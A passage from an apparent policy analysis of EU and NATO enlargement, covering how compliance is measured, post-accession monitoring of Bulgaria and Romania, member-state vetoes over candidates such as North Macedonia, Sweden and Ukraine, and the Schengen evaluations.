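Falkner and Treib traced this mainly to weak enforcement. Workers did not know their rights or feared losing their jobs if they complained. Only 17% of employees in Hungary and 22% in the Czech Republic belonged to a trade union, compared with about 80% in Denmark and Sweden. A first court ruling in a Czech labour case could take three years. Labour inspectors concentrated on safety and undeclared work, and many had technical training that did not prepare them to judge discrimination.

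Falkner and Treib called this pattern a "world of dead letters" and also placed Ireland and Italy in it. They found no sign that governments were taking revenge for the pressure put on them before entry. Governments kept working on EU directives after they had joined, and the same obstacles held back purely national laws. Most of what they describe is therefore closer to lack of capacity than to deliberate evasion. The study covers one field of law in four countries, and the researchers call for more cases.

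### Why infringement counts can mislead

The Commission can easily see when a government has failed to report a new law. It is much less likely to notice when a factory ignores the law, unless someone complains. Weak unions and slow courts therefore allow breaches to continue and keep them out of the statistics.

Suppose country A has 100 breaches of EU law and the Commission hears of 30% of them, while country B has 200 and the Commission hears of 10%. The official count is 30 for A and 20 for B, so B looks better although it breaks the law twice as often.

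Official rates of adoption have a similar weakness. As Falkner and Treib point out, they do not show whether the notified laws are complete or correct. By August 2006 the Czech Republic had notified the Commission of laws for 99.63% of directives, up from 89.88% two years earlier, but it still had no proper body to help victims of discrimination, which the equality directives required.

Weak detection can't fully explain the newcomers' good record. Italy had the most infringements of any member in Sedelmeier's data, while Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia were among the members with the fewest. Yet Falkner and Treib put all four in the same group. Countries with similar enforcement problems can have very different infringement records, partly because some governments are much better than others at passing laws on time.

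The two findings are largely compatible, since they measure different things. Ademmer (2018), in *Capitalist diversity and compliance*, similarly sums up the research as showing that the newer members are good at formal adoption but struggle with implementation. Navrátil and Lovec (2024), in *From New to Indispensable*, are more positive about practice, concluding that these countries have absorbed EU rules much more deeply than a focus on conditions would suggest. But infringement counts leave out most of what the EU asks of candidates on judges, prosecutors and corruption, which EU law barely covers.

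### A review after entry: Bulgaria and Romania

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU on 1 January 2007, although the Commission still had serious concerns about their courts and their efforts against corruption. The EU therefore continued part of the review after entry through the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. The Commission set four benchmarks for Romania and six for Bulgaria and published regular reports on each country's progress.

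Both governments already had the main reward, membership, and at first a bad report had few consequences for them. Dimitrova (2015), in *The Effectiveness and Limitations of Political Integration*, reviews the research on the mechanism and describes its record as mixed. The mechanism became more effective when the EU linked it to EU funds and entry to the Schengen area, which both countries wanted. In 2008 the Commission suspended assistance to Bulgaria after the EU's anti-fraud office investigated large-scale fraud in a farm programme.

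Bulgaria's response to the pressure shows how easily a review can lead to formal measures with limited effect. In 2008, expecting a very negative report, ministers and members of parliament hurriedly prepared two bills on conflicts of interest. The resulting law required public officials to declare their interests when they took office. The Institute for Public Policy's 2010 report, which Dimitrova cites, judged that this left corrupt officials less room but was not enough. Bulgaria had also created several anti-corruption bodies within the government, but they made little use of their powers. Romania did better because its National Anticorruption Directorate began to work well.

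The reports were also useful to people inside the two countries. Bulgaria's association of judges sent the Commission its own assessment of the reforms. In 2012 Bulgarians protesting against a forestry law used the Commission's criticism against a government that had presented itself as pro-European, and they won changes. Similar pressure did not have the same effect in Romania.

The mechanism's effect is hard to isolate. In 2012 the Romanian government tried to remove the president, then gave way to EU demands. The EU had less success with Hungary, which was not under the mechanism. Sedelmeier, whose comparison of the two countries Dimitrova draws on, found that too many pressures were acting on Romania at once to credit any single one. The EU got the best results when it combined material threats with social pressure.

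In October 2019 the Commission concluded that Bulgaria had made enough progress to end the monitoring. The following summer, large crowds in Sofia demanded that the government and the chief prosecutor resign over corruption. The Commission issued its last report on Romania in November 2022 and formally closed the mechanism for both countries in September 2023. The mechanism had lasted more than sixteen years, far longer than either country's accession talks.

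### How reviewers test practice

A reviewer can assess a track record by following cases from start to finish. For corruption, this means counting how many complaints led to investigations, charges, final convictions and the seizure of assets. The stage at which cases drop out is often informative. For example, if prosecutors open 300 investigations and charge four people, a better criminal code will not help much.

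Totals can still mislead, because a prosecution service that needs convictions can charge traffic policemen and leave ministers alone. Reviewers therefore also need to know who the defendants were. Reading case files and sitting in on trials would show them why a case failed. In 2018 the EU and its members agreed to use more case-based peer reviews in the Western Balkans and to introduce trial monitoring for serious corruption and organised crime.

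The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, rates a country's laws and results separately. For technical compliance, assessors grade the country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime. For effectiveness, they grade it as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and punish money laundering. The country has to show that its system works, and it should get a low grade if it has no cases or figures to present.

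The United Arab Emirates did well on the first rating and badly in important parts of the second. In 2020 the FATF found it compliant or largely compliant with most of the 40 recommendations, but gave it the lowest grade for investigating and prosecuting money laundering because it had so few cases for such a large financial centre, especially in Dubai. The FATF put the country on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024.

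Countries often adopt laws without applying them effectively. In 2022 the FATF reported that about half the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but fewer than one in ten got good results. The gap is visible because the FATF grades laws and effectiveness separately. The effectiveness grades depend more on the assessors' judgement than the grades for laws do, and member governments approve the final reports, so a country has some opportunity to argue for a better grade.

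### Help with laws, training and equipment

Institutions and their members often help candidates meet the conditions. The EU's **Twinning** programme pairs a ministry or agency in a candidate state with its counterpart in a member state. An official from the member state usually works full-time in the candidate's ministry or agency for at least a year, and other experts make shorter visits. This suits a new office that has to learn a routine. For narrow questions, such as how to word a customs regulation, **TAIEX** (Technical Assistance and Information Exchange) pays for workshops, study trips and expert visits that normally last a few days.

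The United States runs the **Export Control and Related Border Security** (EXBS) programme through the State Department. Its staff and contractors help governments write export-control laws and set up licensing offices. They also provide detection equipment and train customs officers to recognise sensitive goods, but the partner government's own officials still have to stop prohibited shipments.

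To draw up a nuclear security support plan, the IAEA and a government review the country's nuclear security arrangements together, list the gaps and agree who will fix each one and when. The process is voluntary and confidential, like the agency's peer-review missions, and the prospect of help gives the government a reason to be frank.

### What evaluations of EU assistance found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reviewed EU support for the rule of law in six Western Balkan countries from 2014 to 2020. The EU had set aside about €700 million for this support, roughly 16% of its bilateral aid to those countries. The auditors examined 20 projects and assessed the results of 19, of which 13 had finished.

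The auditors distinguished outputs, such as a training course, from outcomes, such as better-run courts. Ten of the 13 finished projects had fully or mostly delivered their outputs. Five had achieved the intended outcomes and three more were on track. The auditors could not judge the remaining five, because final reports were missing or listed activities but not results. A Twinning project against corruption in Albania had no proper measures of success. Monitors pointed this out in 2017, and nobody had corrected it by 2019. Most of the planned activities took place, but the auditors could not tell whether these activities had reduced the risk of corruption.

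The overall effect on the rule of law was small. Governments strongly supported projects that made courts faster, but gave less support to changes that would make judges more independent. In Serbia, an EU project helped 30 courts cut their backlog from about 1.4 million cases to 571,000. But constitutional changes meant to protect judges from political influence stalled for years, and some judges asked to be excused from cases involving local politicians because they and their families were under pressure.

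Albania's results were nearly the opposite. It vetted its judges and prosecutors with EU support and made the most progress in the region on judicial independence. But the vetting was slow and disruptive, and the backlog of cases grew. The share of Albanians who expected the reforms to have a positive effect fell from 71% in 2016 to 53% in 2019. A reviewer who used backlogs as the main measure would have rated Serbia's reform above Albania's.

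Many of the improvements also depended on continued EU money. National authorities took over only three of the projects. Bosnia and Herzegovina's judicial council still relied heavily on donors after more than fifteen years of assistance. In Kosovo, a project supplied a model and a legal framework for a fund to hold confiscated criminal assets, but the authorities were slow to set the fund up.

### The American cuts of 2025

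Donors can withdraw before a candidate takes over the cost. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid, and within days the State Department suspended almost all the foreign assistance it funded. That budget funds EXBS, so the suspension covered it too, although the government soon exempted some security programmes. USAID, the main American aid agency, which had supported court reform and anti-corruption work in the Western Balkans, stopped running aid programmes on 1 July 2025. That closure did not include EXBS, which is a State Department programme.

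When American assistance is cut, the laws drafted with its help remain in force, but training stops and equipment goes unrepaired. A country may then stop applying those laws even though its government never decided to. A reviewer can ask in advance who pays for salaries, software licences and maintenance, and what would happen if the donor left.

### When money rewards the appearance of reform

The EU now makes more of its aid conditional on reforms. Its Growth Plan for the Western Balkans offers the region's six countries up to €6 billion in grants and cheap loans from 2024 to 2027. Each government agrees with the Commission on a reform agenda, which is divided into steps with money attached. The Commission checks progress twice a year, withholds the money for any missed step, and can eventually give it to another country in the region.

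This addresses one of the auditors' main criticisms, that in the period they examined, a government that stalled on court reform did not automatically lose money for roads or farming. Where the EU did set strict conditions, they often had an effect. In January 2021, for instance, the Commission told Bosnia's judicial council that it would split a grant and pay the second part only if the council made satisfactory use of the first.

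The result depends on whether the Commission pays for adopting a law or for applying it. Suppose that passing an anti-corruption law costs a government 5, in the same units as the payment, and applying it to the government's own allies costs another 40. If the Commission pays 30 for adoption, the government will pass the law but not apply it. If the Commission pays the 30 only once the law is applied, the government will refuse, because the total cost is 45. The EU then gets no law, but it keeps its money and learns that the government is unwilling. To get the law applied, the EU would have to offer more than 45 and pay only after the government applies it.

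Tying payment to results such as convictions gives ministers a reason to pressure judges, whose independence the reform is meant to protect. Agencies may also choose easy cases to reach a target. The Commission can reduce these risks by paying for things that ministers properly control, such as filling an agency's posts, guaranteeing its budget and giving it access to bank and property records. Independent experts can examine a sample of the agency's cases, including those it dropped.

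## When one member blocks a candidate

Even if a candidate properly applies the required laws, one existing member can block it by refusing consent over a dispute between the two. This is called a bilateral veto. The country now called North Macedonia changed its name to end a dispute with Greece, and Bulgaria then blocked North Macedonia's EU talks over history and language. A candidate facing such a veto usually has to bargain with the member blocking it.

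### How many chances to block

Suppose each of the 27 EU members has a 0.1% probability of blocking any one of the 66 decisions to open and close chapters under the old method, independently of the other members and of its own earlier votes. That gives 27 × 66 = 1,782 chances to block. The probability that nobody ever does is

0.999^1,782 ≈ 0.17.

Even if each government consented 999 times in 1,000, the candidate would have an 83% chance of meeting at least one block. Under the EU's current method, which has 39 decisions, the chance is 65% with 27 members. In an institution with ten members and a single decision, it is 1% (1 − 0.999^10).

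Real vetoes are not independent, because most governments never block a candidate and one that has a dispute with it may block it repeatedly. Suppose each of the 27 members has a 1% chance of having a serious dispute with the candidate, and a member with such a dispute blocks at every opportunity. The chance that no member has one is 0.99^27, or 76%, whether there are 66 decisions or only one.

On this second assumption, reducing the number of stages limits how often a member can use its veto, though it can still block the candidate. A government with dozens of decisions to veto can accept a concession, let one stage pass and ask for something else at the next, but if there is only one decision, it has to make all its demands at once.

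### The disputes and their outcomes

Individual members have blocked candidates in several institutions, as China did to India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Austria did to Bulgaria and Romania in the Schengen area. The table covers vetoes in the EU and NATO.

| Veto | Demand | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece on Macedonia (NATO and EU) | A different name for the country | 2008 to 2018 at NATO, 2009 to 2018 in the EU | The country became North Macedonia and joined NATO in 2020 |
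| Bulgaria on North Macedonia (EU) | Concessions on history and language, later a constitutional amendment | Since November 2020 | Unresolved |
| Türkiye on Sweden (NATO) | Action against Kurdish militants, extraditions, an end to arms restrictions | May 2022 to January 2024 | Sweden tightened its terrorism laws and Türkiye ratified |
| Hungary on Sweden (NATO) | An end to Swedish criticism of Hungarian democracy | July 2022 to February 2024 | Hungary ratified after a deal on fighter jets |
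| Hungary on Ukraine (EU) | Under Orbán, mainly that Ukraine stay out; under Magyar, minority rights | 17 months to June 2026, then shorter blocks | Ukraine changed its education law and had opened four of six clusters by early December 2026 |

Greece has a northern region called Macedonia and argued that its neighbour's use of the same name implied a claim to it. NATO considered inviting the neighbour to join at its Bucharest summit in April 2008, but the allies announced that they would do so only once the two countries had settled the name. Greece eventually got what it wanted. The two governments agreed on "North Macedonia" in June 2018, and NATO issued its invitation the following month. But Greece's veto had produced no settlement for nine years, and the agreement depended on a new government in Skopje, in office from 2017, that was willing to accept the political damage at home.

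In November 2020, Bulgaria refused to approve the framework for North Macedonia's EU membership negotiations. Bulgaria regards the Macedonian language as a form of Bulgarian and wanted North Macedonia to acknowledge a shared history. France brokered a compromise in 2022, under which North Macedonia promised to add Bulgarians to the communities named in its constitution, according to Tv Klan's *Dy dekada pritje për BE-në, një tjetër pengesë nga Bullgaria* (2026). Bulgaria then withdrew its objection to the framework, but keeping the promise became a condition for opening the first negotiating chapters.

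The amendment needs a two-thirds majority in North Macedonia's parliament, which the government that made the promise never had. Fakti.bg's *Mickoski* reports that the draft also names Croats, Montenegrins, Slovenes, Jews and Egyptians (a Balkan minority). President Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova told a conference in November 2026 that about 80% of citizens opposed the change. An action plan on minority rights is now a second obstacle. Prime Minister Hristijan Mickoski says 26 member states accept the plan and one does not.

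Mickoski has set two conditions for the amendment, according to Novinite's *Macedonian PM Mickoski*: guaranteed rights for Macedonians in Bulgaria and clear assurances that no member will impose another bilateral veto. The second condition explains much of his reluctance, because a country that changed its name and then faced a new demand has reason to doubt that another concession would bring it much closer to admission. The EU cannot easily reassure it, because 27 governments would have to make a promise that binds their successors.

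### Sweden's wait for NATO

Sweden and Finland applied to NATO together on 18 May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Türkiye accused both of sheltering members of the PKK, the Kurdish militant group it has fought since the 1980s. In June the three governments signed a memorandum in which the applicants promised to deal quickly with Turkish extradition requests and to place no further embargo on arms sales to Türkiye. Türkiye then let NATO invite the two countries but withheld its ratification.

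Finland joined NATO in April 2023. Sweden amended its constitution and made it a crime to take part in a terrorist organisation, yet Türkiye's parliament did not ratify Sweden's membership until 23 January 2024. Three days later the US government approved the sale of F-16 fighters to Türkiye, worth about $23 billion. Türkiye wanted a concession from the US as well as from Sweden, so Sweden could not have ended the veto just by changing its own laws.

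Hungary was the last NATO member to ratify Sweden's accession, on 26 February 2024, three days after Sweden agreed to sell it four more Gripen fighters. Hungarian politicians had complained mostly about Swedish criticism of their democracy. The timing suggests the aircraft deal helped, though it doesn't prove Hungary had been holding out for it. Sweden joined on 7 March, eleven months after Finland, although the two had applied on the same day and NATO had invited both at the same summit.

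### Hungary and Ukraine

Ukraine's EU negotiations formally began on 25 June 2024, but Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, would not let the first cluster open. He opposed Ukrainian membership itself, so Ukraine had little to offer him. In December 2025, Zaikova reported in *Hungary thwarts EUʼs statement on blocʼs expansion due to Ukraineʼs progress* that the other 26 members had accepted a positive assessment of Ukraine's reforms, but Hungary had blocked the joint statement.

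Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026. His government lifted Hungary's 17-month veto, according to Babel's *The EU Council officially opened two more negotiation clusters for Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine and Moldova opened the fundamentals cluster on 15 June. Within days, Hungary alone objected to a letter that would have prepared the next clusters (Pitsuriak 2026, in *Politico*). Magyar argued that opening all six at once would send the wrong signal to the Western Balkan countries, which had been waiting for years. The external relations cluster opened on 14 July, but Hungary held up the others through the summer.

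Magyar had tied his support to 11 demands on the rights of Ukraine's Hungarian minority, most of whom live in Transcarpathia, which borders Hungary. On 12 October Ukraine's parliament passed a law on schooling in minority languages, and President Zelensky signed it that day. The internal market and competitiveness clusters opened on 13 October. With Magyar the veto worked as a bargain, because Ukraine knew what it had to do and the clusters opened soon after it acted.

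A week later Hungary refused to approve the screening results for the last two clusters, which cover the environment, transport, energy, agriculture and regional policy. Its representatives gave no explanation when the other delegations asked for one, according to Prompt Media's *Ungaria blochează din nou negocierile de aderare la UE pentru Ucraina* (2026). Diplomats suspected that the government feared looking too conciliatory at home. Hungary refused again in a vote on 27 October. Antena 3's *Ungaria blochează în continuare negocierile de aderare la UE ale Moldovei* reports that Ireland, which chaired the Council, had expected this, and that one diplomat said the vote was meant to increase the pressure on Hungary.

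Hungary refused twice more, on 3 and 10 November. By then it was saying that it needed more time to study the documents, and Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Vsevolod Chentsov, said Hungary had made no new demands about minorities, according to European Pravda's *Угорщина знову не дала "зелене світло" на відкриття кластерів 4 і 5* (2026). On 20 November the members' ambassadors approved the results without discussion.

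That approval did not open the clusters. According to European Pravda's *Угорщина зняла вето з першого рішення щодо відкриття кластерів 4 і 5* (2026), Ukraine and Moldova still had to submit their negotiating positions, and all 27 members then had to agree on a common EU position for each cluster. A single government can therefore block the opening of a cluster at more than one decision, so the figure of 39 decisions understates the opportunities to block.

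The clusters were still closed in early December. The Kyiv Independent's *Demanding reforms from war-time Ukraine ‘most-difficult’ but necessary part of job* (2026) gave 15 December as the approximate date for opening them. Ukraine and Hungary were planning a joint commission to discuss the block, according to UA.News' *Президент Румынии надеется, что в декабре будут открыты последние переговорные кластеры* (2026).

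The autumn refusals delayed one step by a month and probably did Ukraine little harm. Ukraine cannot provisionally close any chapter until it meets the interim benchmarks on the rule of law. The Commission expects that by the end of June 2027, and Ukraine's parliament has been slow to pass the reforms. Orbán's veto did more harm, because Ukraine could not formally start on those benchmarks while the fundamentals cluster had not been opened. The EU kept working informally with Ukraine on its reforms, so Ukraine did not lose the whole 17 months.

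### Which demands are unrelated to membership?

Hungary's demand on schools is hard to describe as an attempt to extract a concession unrelated to membership, as critics often say of vetoes. The EU's published conditions for membership, the Copenhagen criteria, include the protection of minorities, and outside reviewers had found that Ukraine fell short. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, had criticised Ukraine's limits on teaching in minority languages since 2017, and in June 2022 the European Commission asked Ukraine to finish reforming its minority laws.

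Hungary's later conduct is harder to defend. After Ukraine passed the law, Hungary refused four times without naming anything that Ukraine had left undone. The refusals also held up Moldova, which had no such dispute with Hungary. The other members were partly responsible for Moldova's delay, because Hungary had offered in July to let Moldova go ahead alone and they did not want to separate the two countries.

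Bulgaria also connects its demand with minority rights. Its president, Iliana Yotova, said in February 2026 that naming Bulgarians in the constitution had long been European policy as well as Bulgarian policy, according to Fakti.bg's *Yotova* (2026). She is formally right, because all the members accepted the condition in 2022, though they did so to end Bulgaria's veto. Once a member's demand has become an official condition, later reviewers have to treat the candidate's refusal as a failure to comply.

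A fairer test is whether the member would ask the same of a candidate it had no dispute with, and whether it meets the standard itself. The EU does not generally require candidates to list particular minorities in their constitutions. Bulgaria's own record on minority rights is poor, since the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly ruled against it for refusing to register associations of people who identify as Macedonian.

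The EU also expects candidates to have good relations with their neighbours. In November 2026, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, called such relations and regional cooperation "key preconditions" for accession, according to The Brussels Times' *Western Balkans edge closer to EU as Brussels demands more reforms*. This criterion is reasonable when a candidate threatens its neighbour or claims its land. But it can also make almost any veto over a bilateral dispute look relevant, because the dispute is evidence of bad relations, whichever government caused it.

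### What international law allows

The United Nations faced a similar problem soon after it was founded, when the Soviet Union would not vote to admit Italy and other states unless the UN also admitted several Soviet allies. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, whether a member could attach such a condition to its vote.

Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to any peace-loving state that accepts the Charter's obligations and is able and willing to carry them out. In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that this list of conditions is complete, so a state that meets them qualifies and members may not add others. The Court treated a demand that other states be admitted at the same time as an extra condition, because it had nothing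 to do with the applicant's own merits.

The opinion leaves members considerable freedom. They may consider any fact that they can reasonably and in good faith connect with the listed conditions, and "peace-loving" is a broad term. The Court also distinguished a member's stated reasons from its vote, which it said was a matter of individual judgement and subject to no control. A government breaks the rule if it announces an unlawful condition, but if it votes no without giving a reason, nobody can show that it applied one.

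The opinion was advisory and did not end the deadlock. The UN resolved it in December 1955 by admitting sixteen states together, in a package much like those the Court had objected to. The Court's reasoning is also hard to apply to the EU or NATO, because it relied on the Charter's statement that membership "is open to" qualified states. Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty only lets the allies invite a state, and Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union gives a European state the right to apply.

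Macedonia had a stronger legal position against Greece because Greece had made it a specific promise. In the Interim Accord of 1995, Greece agreed not to object to Macedonia's membership of international organisations as long as they referred to it as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", its provisional name at the UN. Macedonia sued after the Bucharest summit, and the International Court of Justice found in *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011) that Greece had broken its promise.

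Greece had argued that NATO, not Greece, had made the decision. The Court replied that the promise concerned Greece's own conduct, so it did not need to determine how far Greece's objection had influenced the allies. Greek officials had said before, during and after the summit that the name was the "decisive criterion". Greece also pointed out that its neighbour intended to call itself the Republic of Macedonia inside NATO. The Court answered that the accord let Greece object to the name an organisation used for the country, but not to the name the country used for itself.

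Macedonia won little of practical value. The Court declared that Greece had violated the accord but rejected a request to order Greece not to do so again (tportal, *ICJ*, 2011). Macedonia had not asked the Court to reverse NATO's decision, and the allies still needed Greece's consent to invite anyone. More than eighteen months later, Georgievski still described the name dispute as pending in *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 5 December 2011*. NATO kept its condition until the two governments reached an agreement in 2018.

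### The case for keeping vetoes

A new NATO member gains a promise of defence from every existing member, and a new EU member gains a share of the budget and a vote on common laws. Since expulsion is nearly impossible, a government has good reason to want its own say before making such a commitment. A candidate's neighbour may also know more about it than the reviewers do.

Vetoes also let members settle disputes with a candidate while they still have leverage. Once the candidate joins, it has its own veto, which it can use against those members or later candidates. Slovenia blocked Croatia's EU talks for most of 2009 over their sea border. Croatia is now a member and is holding up Montenegro's foreign-policy chapter over another border. If the EU admits states with unresolved disputes, it may bring those disputes into all its other business.

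Larger members such as France, Germany and the Netherlands have a related fear that a new member might elect a different government and then block EU policy, as Hungary did under Orbán, according to European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026). They can use their veto over admission to keep out states that might later misuse a veto.

These arguments support a veto over the final decision more than a veto at each earlier stage. Opening a cluster gives the candidate no vote, little money and no right to join. It mainly starts the formal review of the candidate's reforms, which members need even if they doubt that the candidate should be admitted. By keeping the fundamentals cluster closed, Orbán delayed the EU's formal scrutiny of Ukraine's courts, even though the courts' weaknesses were a reason for caution about admitting Ukraine.

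A supporter of early vetoes could reply that objecting gets harder as accession proceeds. This is a good argument for requiring members to disclose their disputes early, but a weaker one for letting them stop the work. After ten years of negotiations and hundreds of reforms, a government that refuses the final treaty will face great pressure from its partners. An early objection is easier for everyone, and it warns the candidate before it spends money on reforms that may not lead to membership.

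### Majority voting at intermediate stages

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed that members use qualified majority voting to open negotiating clusters and take other intermediate decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members*. A qualified majority normally requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Admitting a state would still require unanimity (Eunews, *Four new countries; the EU needs to rethink its approach*, 2026).

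How much the change would help depends on which decisions count as intermediate. If vetoes are independent, moving only the six cluster openings to majority voting raises the chance of no block from 35% to 41%, because members would still close 33 chapters by unanimity. If they also closed chapters by majority, leaving only the final decision to unanimity, the chance would rise to 97%. But if vetoes come from one member with a lasting dispute, that member can wait for the final vote, and the chance stays at 76%.

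Majority voting would almost certainly have opened Ukraine's first cluster while Orbán was in office, since the other 26 members agreed. It would do less for North Macedonia, because all the members have already written the constitutional amendment into its negotiating framework. It could also make a final veto more valuable to the government that holds it, because by then the candidate would have completed its reforms and might concede almost anything to avoid losing membership. But a government that blocks an otherwise finished accession has to do so in public, against a candidate the Commission has declared ready.

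The governments could probably adopt the proposal without amending the treaty, as with earlier revisions of the method, but they would have to agree to give up their vetoes. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre, calls unanimity "both a shield and a choke point" and notes that even a limited switch to majority voting, in areas such as sanctions, requires a unanimous decision. Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes Internal Reforms For EU Enlargement* (2026) describes member states as more open to flexible accession than before, but still sceptical about giving up their vetoes over foreign policy.

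The Commission has also suggested that a new member could promise, for a limited period, not to block later candidates over bilateral disputes, according to BNT's *ЕК предлага кардинална промяна на политиката на разширяване на ЕС* (2026). If Montenegro joined first, for example, it could not hold up Albania to win a concession. Greece made a similar promise in 1995 and broke it with few consequences. A promise in an EU accession treaty would probably be easier to enforce, because the Commission could take the new member to the EU's own court. The court would still have to decide whether the new member was blocking the candidate over a bilateral dispute or a genuine doubt about its fitness to join. Existing members would make no such promise, so Croatia could still block Montenegro and Bulgaria could still block North Macedonia.

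## Schengen: Bulgaria and Romania after technical clearance

Members can also veto a candidate after it has finished every stage of its review. In June 2011 the EU's governments agreed that Bulgaria and Romania met the conditions for joining the Schengen area, where people normally cross internal borders without passport checks. The members did not lift the last checks for the two countries until 1 January 2025. As with the euro, most Schengen candidates are already EU members, and Bulgaria and Romania had joined the EU in 2007. Their accession treaty obliged them to prepare for Schengen but set no date for their entry.

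### How a Schengen evaluation works

Schengen members rely on one another to control the area's outer borders. Someone who enters through Bulgaria can normally travel on to Austria or Portugal without another check, so members want evidence that a candidate can check arrivals for all of them.

The candidate declares that it is ready and answers a questionnaire about its laws, staff and equipment. Experts from the member states and the Commission then visit border crossings, police offices, consulates and the offices that run shared databases. The main database, the Schengen Information System, holds alerts on wanted and missing people, stolen property and foreigners whom a member has refused entry. The experts report their findings, the candidate draws up an action plan to correct any faults, and reviewers may return to check the results.

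The table gives examples of very specific findings from visits to Bulgaria and Romania. They come from the European Commission's *Report of the complementary voluntary fact-finding mission to Romania and Bulgaria* (2022) and *Report of the third voluntary fact-finding mission to Bulgaria* (2023) and, for border staff, from the Dutch government's letter to parliament, *JBZ-Raad* (2022). None of these findings changed the experts' view that both countries were ready.

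| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Border staff | Romania had trouble filling all its border police posts |
| Visa appointments | Applicants at Romania's Istanbul consulate waited about a month, against a limit of two weeks |
| Forged documents | Bulgaria's Istanbul consulate relied on other members' advisers to detect them |
| Data protection | Both countries needed to audit their own use of the databases more thoroughly |
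| Police cooperation | Bulgaria had not fully automated its exchange of information, including with Europol |

The European Commission's *Making Schengen stronger with the full participation of Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia* (2022) describes Croatia's evaluation, which ran from 2016 to 2020. The Commission concluded in 2019 that Croatia met the conditions but still had work to do at its external borders. It sent a team back in November 2020 and closed the action plan in February 2021. In response to abuses against migrants at its border, Croatia set up an independent body in June 2021 to observe its border police. In November 2022, Croatia agreed to let the observers make unannounced visits anywhere on the border.

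After a country passes its evaluation, the Council must still decide to lift the border checks, with the consent of every state that already applies the Schengen rules in full. Bulgaria and Romania's accession treaty required the Council to verify that they met the conditions before deciding, but did not require it to decide afterwards. The Commission argued that a country that completes its evaluations has a "legitimate expectation" of joining. This gave the two countries a good argument, but they still could not join while one member refused.

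### Clearance and refusal in 2011

The evaluation of Bulgaria and Romania began in 2009. On 9 June 2011 the Council concluded that "the preconditions have been fulfilled" for lifting checks at their air, land and sea borders, and promised to return to the matter by September. According to *Schengen Council declares Bulgaria and Romania prepared*, Sándor Pintér, the Hungarian minister who chaired the meeting, said even the Netherlands had accepted the conclusion.

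France and Germany had already opposed the original plan to admit Bulgaria and Romania that spring, citing corruption and organised crime (Novinite, *Dutch Say Firm No on Bulgaria's Gradual Schengen Entry*). On 22 September the Netherlands and Finland vetoed the two countries' entry. All the other members were ready to accept a compromise from Poland, which then chaired the Council (Agence Europe, *Finland and Netherlands block Schengen enlargement*, 2011). Finland later dropped its objection, but the Netherlands did not.

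Finland's interior minister, Päivi Räsänen, admitted that the two countries met the technical requirements. OCCRP's *Romania and Bulgaria* (2011) reports that she told Finnish television she lacked full confidence in their ability to secure the EU's outer borders, partly because of corruption. Corruption was relevant to Schengen because a guard who takes bribes can let people through a well-equipped crossing, and inspectors whose visits are announced are unlikely to see it happen.

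The Schengen evaluation had not set a standard for the courts or for corruption convictions. OSW (2011), a Polish research institute, concluded that members had re-evaluated the criteria for entry. They now linked their decision to reports under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, the EU's separate monitoring of the two countries' courts and anti-corruption work. So Bulgaria and Romania had to satisfy a second set of reviewers after passing the first review.

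### Fresh evidence from voluntary missions

Between the 2011 evaluation and 2022, the EU changed many of its border rules and databases. The Dutch government told its parliament that it could not decide on the basis of an evaluation that old. This was reasonable, although the evaluation was out of date largely because the Netherlands and others had refused to act on it.

Members also had no formal way to update the earlier findings, because the EU's 2022 regulation on Schengen evaluations did not allow them to reassess countries that had passed but not yet joined. Full members undergo regular evaluations, sometimes without notice. By keeping Bulgaria and Romania out, the other governments therefore went without the evaluations that would have produced current evidence.

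The two countries got around this by inviting experts voluntarily. In October 2022, a team with 17 experts from member states and five from the Commission spent three days in each country. The invitation had focused on borders and police cooperation, but other governments asked for a wider review. One member state then wanted more information, so a second team came in November to examine visas, data protection and judicial cooperation. Both teams concluded that the two countries still met the conditions.

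The new evidence helped change the Dutch position on Romania. Dutch experts took part in the November visit to Romania, and on 22 November the Commission reported that Romania had also met its benchmarks on courts and corruption. On 2 December the Dutch government said it would support Romania's entry.

For Bulgaria, the Netherlands also wanted a new Commission report on the courts. Bulgaria could not meet this demand itself, and the Commission had not written such a report since 2019, when it decided that Bulgaria had made enough progress. The Dutch government's more substantial objection was that Bulgaria lacked a track record of prosecuting and trying corruption cases. It pointed out that several border police officers had been charged that October. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, suggested that people could cross the Bulgarian border for €50. The EU's home affairs commissioner,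 Ylva Johansson, replied that she had no such information, according to BGNES's *Commission adamant that Bulgaria is ready for Schengen*.

A third team visited Bulgaria in November 2023, again because one member had asked for more information. The team included two Dutch experts and one Austrian. It found that Bulgaria had added staff and equipment at its border with Türkiye, where irregular crossings had fallen by 30% in the year to October. The Netherlands consented to Bulgaria's entry the following month.

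### Austria's case

On 8 December 2022, EU ministers admitted Croatia to Schengen but not Bulgaria or Romania. Austria vetoed both, although it had supported Romania's entry as late as mid-November, according to OSW's *Austria vetoes Romania and Bulgaria entering Schengen* (2022). Romania had overcome the long-standing Dutch objection only weeks before the veto.

Austria's interior minister, Gerhard Karner, argued that a system that did not work should not be enlarged. Austria's only external Schengen borders are at its airports, yet its police apprehended more than 100,000 migrants in 2022, and more than three-quarters of them had not been registered in any other EU country. Asylum applications nearly tripled that year to about 110,000, one of the highest numbers per head in the EU. Austria had a real grievance, but it also had to show that Bulgaria and Romania were responsible for much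 of the problem.

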